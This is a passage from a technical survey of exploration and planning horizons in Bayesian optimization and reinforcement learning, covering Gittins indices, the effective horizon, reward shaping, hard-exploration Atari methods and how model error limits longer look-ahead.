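The second step gives most of the improvement. The third and fourth add little, and each takes at least five times as long as the step before. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because larger trees are harder to optimise and deeper plans rely more on the model being accurate. The batch method, which uses the same idea as ENS, did slightly better than the four-step tree in less than a tenth of the time.

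The gain from the second step varied widely between functions. On two functions from the Shekel family, the two-step tree raised the score from about 0.35 to 0.83. Without those two, the average gain falls from 15 percentage points to about 6. On the Eggholder function, expected improvement scored 0.627 and the two-step tree only 0.478.

### Later results on look-ahead

Cheon and colleagues tested two-step look-ahead without model error by giving the program the exact model that had generated the test function, a single random draw on a grid of 1,331 points. They counted the experiments needed to find the maximum, including the random ones at the start. With the best number of random starting points for each method, two-step look-ahead needed 72.9 experiments on average (11 starting points) and expected improvement needed 76.4 (16 starting points), so look-ahead needed about 5 per cent fewer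 on this one function. The number of starting points mattered more for expected improvement, which needed about 94 experiments when it started from one random point.

Look-ahead alone does not always produce a large gain. Zhang and Chen (2025) trained a neural network on simulated searches in *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization*. They labelled each simulated experiment with the improvement that followed it by the end of the search, so the network learned to account for later results without planning ahead at each choice. This method had the best or nearly the best final result across their benchmarks, with the largest gains on problems with many dimensions. Explicit two-step look-ahead gained less under the same budget.

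Cheon, Lee and colleagues (2024) also moved the planning into training. In *EARL-BO*, they used reinforcement learning to approximate multi-step look-ahead in high-dimensional problems, and reported significantly better results than existing look-ahead methods. One-step rules remain common in practice. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) attributes this to how little computation these rules need and notes that even two-step look-ahead is often impractical.

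"One-step look-ahead" can also refer to rules that judge an experiment by the model's resulting predictions across the whole range of settings. Takeno (2026), in *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization*, studies a rule of this kind, which chooses the experiment that most reduces uncertainty at the settings most likely to be the best. It may therefore pick a setting that has little chance of being the best. Takeno proves that a version with an added preference for uncertain settings comes arbitrarily close to the best setting, on average, as the number of experiments grows. Takeno needs this preference for the proof because reductions in uncertainty do not always have diminishing returns, so a rule that is best for one step may not be good over many.

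### When each experiment has its own price

If experiments have different prices, the one-step rule subtracts the price from the expected improvement, but it can still choose the wrong order. Suppose a company can test two recipes and will use only the better one it has tested. A reliable recipe costs 5 to test and is worth 10. A long shot costs 2 to test and is worth 30 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The one-step rule tests the reliable recipe first, because its expected net gain is 5 and the long shot's is 4. Testing the long shot first is better, because the company can skip the reliable recipe's test if the long shot succeeds. The expected total gain is 8 in that order and 7 in the other.

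The one-step rule tests the reliable recipe first, because its expected improvement minus its price is 5, compared with 4 for the long shot. The long shot is still worth testing afterwards, and the company earns 7 on average. If the company tests the long shot first, it earns 8 on average, because it can skip the reliable recipe whenever the long shot succeeds.

Economists call this problem Pandora's box. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that the optimal policy, which Martin Weitzman discovered, is nearly as simple as the one-step rule. Each recipe has a Gittins index, as each arm of a bandit does. A recipe's index is the value of the best result so far at which the expected gain from testing that recipe equals the price of the test. The reliable recipe's index is 5, because 10 − 5 equals the price of its test. The long shot's index is 20, because 0.2 × (30 − 20) equals the price of its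 test. The company tests the recipe with the highest index first and stops when its best result is at least as high as every remaining index.

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) uses this index to choose experiments in Bayesian optimization. As with bandits, the index is guaranteed to be optimal only when the options are independent. In most Bayesian optimization problems, similar settings have similar values, so the index is only an approximation there.

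## Grid worlds and Atari games: finding a reward that is rarely seen

The planners used in drug screening start with a model that gives every compound a probability of being active. An agent learning to play a video game usually has no such model. It doesn't know what its actions do or which of them earn points, so it cannot plan even one step ahead and must learn by trial and error. Much of reinforcement learning deals with this situation, and sparse rewards make it far harder, because an agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received.

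### Exploring at random

Many learning methods keep an estimate of each Q-value and update it as the agent plays. The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, the agent picks one of the A available actions at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action that looks best 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. Without the random moves, it could get stuck repeating a poor action, as a greedy bandit player can.

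Dann, Mansour and colleagues call this kind of rule myopic exploration in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). The agent picks its random moves without regard to how uncertain it is about each action, so it is as likely to repeat an action it knows is bad as to try a new one.

Suppose a task has 10 decisions with two actions each, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward. Until the agent's first success, all its value estimates are zero, so it breaks ties at random and succeeds in one episode out of 1,024 on average. It needs about 710 episodes for an even chance of seeing the reward once. An agent that never repeated a sequence would need 512 for the same chance.

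In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps for an even chance of finding the best policy, where T is the number of decisions and A is the number of actions available at each. That is about 5,000 steps in the example, but about 10²⁵ for 50 decisions with three actions. Yet standard algorithms master many games of that length within a few million steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues set out to explain why.

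### Random play as a guide

Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 problems from common benchmarks in a dataset called BRIDGE. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the computer-generated games in Procgen, and 33 small mazes from MiniGrid. All are deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same results. The researchers shortened some games so that episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. They then used a program to list every state, which let them calculate exact Q-values and compare them with what learning algorithms achieved.

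Surprisingly, in 104 of the 155 problems it was optimal to always choose the action with the highest Q-value, calculated as if the agent would play completely at random afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network's policy in small updates, for five million steps on each problem.

| Is it optimal to be greedy on random-play Q-values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
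|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second.

This policy is greedy, but it accounts for more than immediate rewards because a random-play Q-value counts every reward up to the end of the episode. The Q-value is calculated as if the agent will play badly from the next step on, but it only has to rank the actions correctly.

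In the corridor, action A gives a reward of 1 now, and action B can lead to a reward of 10 three decisions later. Suppose each of those three decisions has two doors, and the wrong one ends the task with no reward. With no discounting, B followed by random play is worth 10 × (1/2)³ = 1.25, which is more than 1, so the policy correctly chooses B. With three doors per decision, only one of them correct, that value falls to 0.37, and the policy wrongly chooses A.

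### GORP and the effective horizon

A few steps of planning before the random play can correct such a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues built this into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, which needs no model of the game:

1. For every possible sequence of k actions, play m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random to the end.
2. Average the total reward of the m episodes for each sequence.
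3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Start all later episodes with the actions kept so far, and repeat until every decision has an action.

GORP also estimates what happens after the k steps, so it can often succeed with a look-ahead shorter than the four steps the corridor required earlier. The table applies when GORP plays enough random episodes.

| Doors at each decision | Value of B followed by random play | Smallest k that chooses B |
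|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 |

Planning enough steps is only half the requirement, because the averages must also be accurate enough to rank the actions. GORP goes through T rounds, each with Aᵏ sequences of m episodes, and each episode lasts T steps. The total is

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy, where A is the number of actions, k is the number of steps planned ahead and m is the number of random episodes. With two actions, doubling the number of random episodes adds one to this sum, the same as planning one step further. The number of steps GORP needs grows as A^H, compared with A^T in the worst case, where T is the full length of the task.

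Laidlaw and colleagues also derived an upper limit for problems without negative rewards. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

H ≤ k + log_A(Q × V* / Δ²)

Q is an action's value with k-step planning and random play, V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. The limit uses the state on the best path where the right-hand side is largest. When Δ is small, the agent needs many random episodes to tell the actions apart.

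### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

In the task where one sequence out of 1,024 earns a reward, greedy choice on exact random-play Q-values would be optimal, because the correct first action has a value of 1/512 and the wrong one has a value of 0. But the agent has to estimate these values by playing, and only one in 512 random episodes that start with the correct action earns the reward. In general, with A actions and T steps, the correct action's value Q and its lead Δ over the other actions are both 1/A^(T−1), and V* is 1. The formula therefore gives an H of about T, which is no better than the worst case. This may explain some of the 24 problems where PPO failed even though the random-play values ranked the actions correctly.

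Now suppose that each correct action pays 1 and the first mistake ends all further rewards. A single random episode per action is enough, because it earns at least 1 after a correct action and nothing after a wrong one. With k = 1 and m = 1, H is 1. For ten decisions with two actions each, GORP needs 10² × 2 = 200 steps.

If the game instead gives the sum of the same rewards at the end of the episode, nothing changes for GORP, because it compares totals. H is still 1, although the agent receives no reward until the tenth step. The delay is harmless here as long as random play after a correct action still leads to a visibly better total. A planner that counts only the next k rewards would have to look all ten steps ahead.

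A real game usually falls between these extremes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2. GORP would therefore need at most about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and the deep Q-network (DQN), another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, less than a hundredth of GORP's limit.

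### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues used several formulas to predict how many steps PPO and DQN would need to learn, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. One formula, the effective planning window, measures how many steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The correlations below compare the predicted and actual rankings of the problems by difficulty, and the last column gives the median factor by which each formula was wrong for PPO.

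| Formula based on | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times |
| Full length of the task | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times |

Both formulas include some look-ahead, so the difference between the first two rows suggests how much the estimate of later rewards matters. For comparison, the results of PPO and DQN had a correlation of 0.77. The effective horizon also correctly predicted, in 86 per cent of cases, whether each algorithm would solve a problem within five million steps.

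PPO and DQN work differently from GORP, so a good prediction does not prove that they succeed for the same reason. Laidlaw and colleagues give some further evidence. They describe two variants of GORP that are closer to PPO and DQN and have similar guarantees. They also ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, where it outscored both algorithms in two games and one of them in three more.

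Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete list of a game's states, which is infeasible for most full-length games. The measure also leaves out generalization, an agent's ability to use what it learned in one state when it reaches a similar one.

### Games with an element of chance

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is unreliable when the same actions can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made all 155 problems random by adding "sticky actions", a 25 per cent chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest random-play Q-value still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return.

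The SQIRL algorithm replaced GORP. Like GORP, it explores by random play, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward from any state, including states the agent has never visited. For k above 1, it then updates these predictions k − 1 times, each time assuming that the agent will make the best choice one step later. PPO solved 96 of the random problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. It scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three of six full-length Atari games and lower than both in two.

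The researchers tuned k (from 1 to 5) and m separately for each problem, so they present SQIRL as a way to understand learning rather than as a practical replacement for PPO.

### Leaving breadcrumbs

If a reward is too rare for random play to find, a designer can add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The usual method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a score Φ(s), such as its closeness to the exit of a maze. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). These extra rewards add up to zero over any loop, so an agent cannot accumulate extra reward by walking in circles.

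Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 mazes to see whether the effective horizon predicts how much shaping speeds up learning. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The effective planning window had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70), so neither measure fully explains the effect.

Extra rewards can also make learning harder. Dann and colleagues compare three grids with the same layout and the same best path, which takes all 13 moves of an episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 in each grid.

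The first grid has no other reward. An agent that moves at random among four directions makes a particular sequence of 13 moves once in about 67 million episodes. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 does so once in about 7 × 10²⁰ episodes if its current estimates favour a wrong move at every step.

In the second grid, small rewards of 1/26 lie along the best path. If there is one every two steps, an agent that has learned to reach one reward needs only two particular moves to find the next. It makes them about once in 1,600 attempts, even if its estimates favour other moves.

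The third grid has a trail of crumbs that leads to the opposite corner. The agent quickly learns to follow it, although all the crumbs together are worth less than the goal. The agent then has to abandon the whole trail at once to discover anything better, and that discovery is as unlikely as in the first grid.

Dann and colleagues measure this difficulty with what they call the myopic exploration gap, α. For a given greedy policy, it is the largest value, over all alternative policies, of

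(value of the alternative − value of the current policy) / √c

Here c ≥ 1 measures how badly exploration covers the two policies. It is the smallest number for which neither policy takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. A better policy close to the current one therefore counts for more than a much better policy that the agent almost never tries. The number of episodes in which ε-greedy learning uses a poor policy grows at most as 1/α², and in some problems it grows that fast.

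| Grid | Size of the gap for a poor policy |
|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal | ½(ε/A)^(T/2) for many poor policies |
| Crumbs every B steps towards the goal | At least (1/2T)(ε/A)^(B/2) |
| Crumbs leading away from the goal | ½(ε/A)^(T/2) once the agent collects every crumb |

The exponent falls from T to B only when the crumbs lead the right way.

Dann and colleagues use the same measure to conclude, surprisingly, that potential-based shaping does not help ε-greedy exploration itself. They assume that Φ is zero at the start and the end, so the extra rewards cancel out over a whole episode. Every policy then keeps the same total reward, and α does not change in problems with a separate estimate for each state. Where shaping speeds up learning, they attribute the gain to the agent's initial estimates. If these are too high, for example, each action the agent tries returns less than estimated,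 so it moves on to the others.

The cancellation depends on that assumption. If time runs out mid-maze and the agent keeps the credit for its progress, episodes that came closer to the exit have higher totals, so the agent can learn which way to go even from random play.

A problem that a greedy planner solves easily can also be hard for a greedy learner. Dann and colleagues point out that even when taking the highest immediate reward is optimal, distracting rewards a little further on can mislead an ε-greedy agent that is still learning its Q-values. Exploration is easier when actions barely affect the next state, because every policy then visits nearly the same states. If actions don't affect the next state at all, the problem is a contextual bandit.

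### When small improvements all look bad

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means it repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. DeWeese and Qu (2026) explain in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* why these methods can get stuck even when the agent can calculate that direction exactly.

Their main example has two states, left and right. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The agent cannot see which state it is in, so its policy is a single number θ, the probability of choosing "right" at each step. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6. The expected total cost is 1.2 for always choosing "right" and 5.4 for always choosing "left".

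An agent that always chooses "left" will not change by itself. Suppose it is on the left, where staying forever gives a total penalty of 5. If it chooses "right" once and then returns to its usual policy, it receives a penalty of 2 for crossing over and another 2 for coming back, and the total rises to 6.8. If it chooses "right" two, three or four times before returning, the total is 5.84, 5.07 or 4.46, so it benefits only if it chooses "right" at least four times.

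The ordinary policy gradient measures only the first of these changes. If θ rises from 0 to a tiny number, the chance of choosing "right" once is proportional to θ, but the chance of choosing it twice is proportional to θ², which is negligible in comparison. The gradient therefore measures the effect of changing one action at a time, with later behavior unchanged. Greedy choice on a Q-value uses the same kind of one-step test.

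DeWeese and Qu test each change to the policy over more steps. Their k-step policy gradient treats the policy as a random choice between fixed rules, here "always left" and "always right". The agent draws a rule, follows it for k steps and then draws again. In the two-state example, the bad policy stops being a trap at k = 3. An agent that starts on the left needs four steps to benefit from choosing "right", but one that starts on the right benefits immediately, so three steps are enough on average.

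They tested four other small problems. In one of them, the agent stands in the middle of a row of seven cells. The left end gives a reward of 1 per step and the right end gives 20, but the two cells before the right end each give a penalty of 3. An agent that has learned to go left stays there. The table shows the total discounted reward, with penalties counted as negative.

| Problem | Reward where ordinary learning gets stuck | Best reward | Smallest k that escapes |
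|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | −5.4 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Two agents that earn more by matching numbers | 24.2 | 95.8 | 3 |
| Grid with two paths | 34.4 | 142.5 | 4 |
| Row of seven cells | 7.3 | 140.7 | 6 |
| Two agents that must press buttons together | 41.7 | 152.2 | 7 |

In the row of seven cells, the large reward is only three steps from the start, but the method needs k = 6. An agent stuck on the bad policy spends most of its time at the left-hand end, six steps from the reward, so it mostly tests changes there.

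DeWeese and Qu prove that the shortfall at any point where k-step learning can get stuck is at most 8γᵏ/(1 − γ) times the largest single cost or reward. This bound shrinks quickly with k but starts very high. At γ = 0.9 it is informative only from k = 14, because any two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest single cost or reward. In all five examples, learning escapes at a much smaller k. The method needs more computation as k grows, and the results so far come from theory and small simulations in which the agent knows the rules.

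### Montezuma's Revenge and other hard games

In 2015, DQN learned many Atari games but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross several rooms, collect keys and avoid traps before earning many points. Pitfall! is even harder. According to Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the player loses a few points for hitting an enemy, so most algorithms learn to stand still and never reach the treasure.

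One early solution was to start the agent near the reward. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes an agent trained with PPO that began each game from a state chosen from one recording of a human player. It reached a score of 74,500. Training of this kind usually begins near the end of the recording and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, so the next reward is always close.

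When no human recording is available, researchers have mostly added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (RND), for example, rewards states where a neural network makes poor predictions, which tend to be states the agent has rarely seen. The bonus works like the one for uncertain arms in a bandit. It fades as the agent explores, so the agent may leave a promising region and never find its way back.

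Go-Explore, which Uber's researchers developed, stores the states it has visited in an archive. It picks one, returns to it directly and explores from there, so it does not have to repeat a long, lucky sequence of random moves before trying something new.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) takes this further with GowU, a method that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for 3 to 20 steps. If the player loses a life, the program replaces that copy with the surviving copy that has the highest score, or the one in the least familiar state if scores are tied. If every copy fails, the program returns them all to earlier saved states. A second phase learns a policy from the best runs, again by starting near the end and working backwards.

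| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME (novelty bonus) | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (novelty bonus) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The scores for the other methods come from their original papers, so the training budgets differ. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the preference for unfamiliar states on Montezuma's Revenge, the search failed. Exploration took far fewer game frames than learning a reliable policy from the runs it found.

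The finished policy plays from the screen alone, but the search needs a game that a program can save and restore. That rules out most physical robots, though not simulated ones. GowU also learned to open a door, hammer a nail and move a ball with a simulated robot hand, with success rates of 95 to 100 per cent. For these tasks the researchers added an intermediate reward of 1 for first touching the object.

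*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a bonus to Go-Explore for states around any region that the agent has circled but not entered, such as a closed room. It found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. In worlds where both found the goal, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. The bonus did not change the score on Montezuma's Revenge, because such regions are rare in that game.

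A bonus for surprise also creates the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent can keep watching a screen of random static forever because it never learns to predict the static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the bonus on learning progress instead, so static soon stops attracting the agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, this method reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

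Ordinary exploration can also make substantial progress when simulation is fast. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained PPO from scratch on Craftax, a survival game with a dungeon of increasingly difficult levels. After 20 billion steps, the agent earned 71 per cent of the maximum return and reached level 6. Craftax rewards players for individual achievements, so it resembles the grid with small rewards along the way more than it does Montezuma's Revenge.

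### Starting from something better than random play

The effective horizon can also be calculated for policies that do not play randomly. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it with policies that had already learned from human players or similar games, and started PPO from the same policies in 82 of their problems. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much this changed the time PPO needed. A starting policy that already makes sensible moves reaches a distant reward far more often than random play does.

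Language models start a game with much more prior knowledge. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the dungeon game NetHack in September 2026, apparently the first recorded win by a language-model agent. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, with access to the game's source code and software it had written to help it play. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that in October, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the final boss of Minecraft after just over a day of play. They wrote 2,783 small programs during the run, which cost about $520.

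Random moves would almost never reach either ending, and knowing the rules was not enough for earlier models. Kenny notes that a model can explain a monster or an item well but fail to use that knowledge during play.

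## Planning with an inaccurate model: when looking further ahead makes choices worse

GowU and Go-Explore search inside the game itself, so they always see the true result of an action. Robots and electricity traders usually can't search the real world this way, so they plan with a model estimated from data. A longer look-ahead takes in more future rewards but also more of the model's errors, and past some length the errors outweigh the benefit of the extra rewards.

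### What extra steps gain when the model is exact

Suppose that a planner has an exact model and looks k steps ahead at every turn, adding a discounted estimate of the value of the state it would reach. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

2γᵏε / (1 − γ)

The error in the estimate shifts the total for each action by at most γᵏε. One action may look that much better than it is and another that much worse, so the chosen action is at most 2γᵏε worse than the best one. The planner can make this mistake at every step, so the bound is the discounted sum of those losses. The table gives the bound for estimates that are wrong by at most 1.

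| Steps of look-ahead k | Largest loss at γ = 0.9 | Largest loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 198 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 190 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 164 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 148 |

Seven more steps roughly halve the bound at γ = 0.9, but it takes 69 more at γ = 0.99.

The bound also applies to a planner that ignores rewards after its k steps. Such a planner treats every state at the end of its window as equally valuable, and adding a constant to all the estimates does not change its choice. The best constant is wrong by at most D/2, where D is the largest difference in value between two states, so the loss is at most γᵏD/(1 − γ). In the corridor, D is 10, so the bound for a three-step planner at γ = 0.9 is 72.9. The planner's actual loss is 6.29 because it makes its mistake only once. The bound always falls as k grows, but the actual loss can rise, as it did when the Tiger planner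 went from four steps to five.

### How model errors add up

Each extra step of look-ahead replaces part of an estimate with a model's prediction. That prediction is correct if the model is exact, but an inaccurate model's prediction may be worse than the estimate it replaces. Suppose a model gets the next state right 95 per cent of the time, and after one mistake every later predicted state is wrong too. The fifth predicted state is then right with probability 0.77, the tenth with probability 0.60 and the twentieth with probability 0.36.

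Planning also tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 2 or follow a plan with two choices at each step. Every such plan is worth 0, but the model's predictions of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a one-step look-ahead there are two plans, and the chance that at least one looks better than 2 is 4.5 per cent. With four steps there are 16 plans and the chance is 31 per cent. With seven steps there are 128 plans, and the agent gives up the guaranteed reward 95 per cent of the time. Real plans share steps, so their errors are related and the effect is weaker, but having more plans still makes it more likely that one looks good by mistake.

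### Planning with a smaller discount factor

An agent can also shorten its planning horizon by using a smaller discount factor than the one in its true objective. Suppose there are two states, one paying 5 more than the other, and two actions, X and Y, with X paying 1 more than Y. Each action actually leads to the better state half the time, so X is always the right choice.

The agent knows the rewards but not the probabilities, so it tries each action 10 times and uses the observed frequencies. It prefers Y if Y's frequency exceeds X's by more than 0.2/γ. This happens with probability 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.5, and it never happens at γ = 0. A smaller discount factor gives less weight to the agent's poor estimates.

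Greedy choice can also cause mistakes. If Y really led to the better state 90 per cent of the time and X only 40 per cent, Y would be the better choice at any γ above 0.4, but a greedy agent would always choose X.

Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015) analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax, and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. It plans with a discount factor γ, but its performance counts at a larger one, γₑ. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss is at most

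Rmax (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2SAN/p) / 2n)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at γ for some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, measured as the most that a policy's value can change when the discount factor rises from γ to γₑ. It is 0 when the two are equal. The second term is the loss from the inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data and grows with γ. N also grows with γ. At γ = 0 only the greedy policy is possible, so N is 1. As γ rises, N can approach the total number of policies, which is 1,024 for 10 states and two actions. When data are limited, a large N makes it easier for sampling errors to make a bad policy look best, just as a very flexible statistical model can fit noise.

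The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γₑ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, yet the bound's first term alone is 90 at γ = 0.9. The researchers therefore tested the idea on small random problems with 10 states and two actions. They estimated a model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions, planned with various discount factors, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true problem with γₑ = 0.99. As γ increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ was below 0.99 and increased with more data.

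### A tighter accounting, and hidden states

Lefebvre and Durand divide the loss differently. Any problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing. In the corridor it is about 0.46.

They split the loss into two parts: the loss from planning with a smaller γ when the model is exact, and the further loss from planning with the estimated model at that γ. They measure both in the true problem at the Blackwell discount factor, so a smaller γ adds no loss unless it changes what the agent does. In the corridor, planning with γ = 0.5 instead of 0.99 causes no loss by this measure, while the first term of the 2015 bound is 98 times the largest reward.

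Their bound on the total loss also falls as the action variation δ falls, which they measure only in the states where the policies disagree. In random problems, the new bound tended to be tighter than the old one when the model was fairly accurate or γ was close to 1.

Lefebvre and Durand then extend the analysis to agents that cannot see the state and act on a summary of their past observations. They conclude that shorter planning may be especially useful for these agents. One possible reason is that the same summary can arise in several states, so its value is an average of theirs. If one state is worth 10 and another 0 under a fixed policy, a summary is worth 7 when the first state has a probability of 0.7, and 3 when it has a probability of 0.3. The difference shrinks from 10 between the states to 4 between the summaries.

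The Tiger problem shows that this argument has limits. If the agent could see the tiger, both states would be worth 200, so the difference would be 0. When the tiger is hidden, the best policy's value ranges from 19.4 at even odds to 28.4 when the agent is certain, because knowing where the tiger is is then valuable. Lefebvre and Durand's comparison accounts for the value lost by not seeing the state, which in Tiger is about 180 at even odds. Planning fewer steps ahead reduces the harm from a poor model, but it also makes an agent less likely to give up immediate reward for information.

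### Changing only the length of the plan

*HaM-World* (2026) tests planning length directly. The system learns a model of simulated machines, such as a cart that must balance a pole, and uses it to plan at every step. The planner samples 128 action sequences and scores each by its predicted rewards plus an estimate of the value at the end. It then keeps the 16 with the highest scores and samples new sequences around them, for six rounds in total.

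The researchers trained the system for 100,000 steps with six-step plans. They then kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the planning length.

| Task | Score with 6 steps | Best length tested | Score at best length | Score with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
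| Reach a target | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Twenty-step plans took three to five times as long to compute as six-step plans and did worse on three of the four tasks. On the spinning task, the score fell by 86 per cent. The gains from longer plans on the other two tasks were small, at 4.7 and 11.8 points, compared with standard deviations of 3.8 and 8.4 across separately trained copies.

The model's prediction error grew with sequence length. On the spinning task it was 0.72 after three steps, 2.53 after seven and 11.55 after twenty. But error alone does not explain the drop in scores. On the reaching task, the error after twenty steps was larger, at 14.05, yet the score fell by only 16 per cent. The planner also had no more samples for searching the longer sequences, so some of the drop may come from a less thorough search.

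A planner can tolerate model errors that don't change how its options rank. *HaM-World* tested ranking in 600 situations by giving its own model and an earlier one, TD-MPC2, the same 64 action sequences to rank. Its model put the best sequence first 33 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for TD-MPC2. Taking the first action of the top-ranked sequence led to an average score of 123 with *HaM-World*'s model and 97 with TD-MPC2.

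### The most accurate model is not always the best planner

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that judging a model by how well it predicts the next step, as researchers often do, can be misleading. He reproduced LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the next frames of a game in compressed form, on TwoRoom, a game in which an agent must reach a goal in two rooms joined by a door. The planner looks 25 steps ahead, scores each plan by how close its predicted end is to the goal, and carries out the best one in full before planning again.

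Singh compared two versions he trained with the original researchers' released version. The table gives one-step error relative to a prediction that nothing moves, so lower is better. Each percentage is the share of 50 games in which the agent reached the goal. The goals were places that a recorded agent had reached 25 or 100 frames later.

| Model | One-step error | Near goal (25 frames), 50 steps allowed | Far goal (100 frames), 50 steps allowed | Far goal, 150 steps allowed |
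|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original researchers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, the more accurate models did better. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, and the middle one did worst. With 50 steps allowed, agents using the two more accurate models finished an average of 123 and 117 units from the far goal, while an agent moving at random finished 111 units away. The agents using the more accurate models tended to overshoot, so allowing more steps helped little.

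Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions whose harm appears only at the end of the plan, but he did not test this. The comparison is also limited because he trained each version only once and took the far goals only from recordings in which the agent had run out of time. The least accurate model used one past frame as input while the others used three, which could also explain the result.

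The planning window was the same throughout, so the experiment does not measure the effect of looking further ahead. A 25-step window covers the whole route to a near goal but only about a quarter of the recorded route to a far one. Beyond the window, the planner uses distance to the goal to estimate the future, and better one-step predictions do not improve that estimate.

### Batteries and price forecasts

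A battery owner can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. A greedy owner sells whatever is stored and buys only when the price is negative, because buying otherwise costs money now. How far ahead the owner should plan depends on the battery and the quality of the price forecasts.

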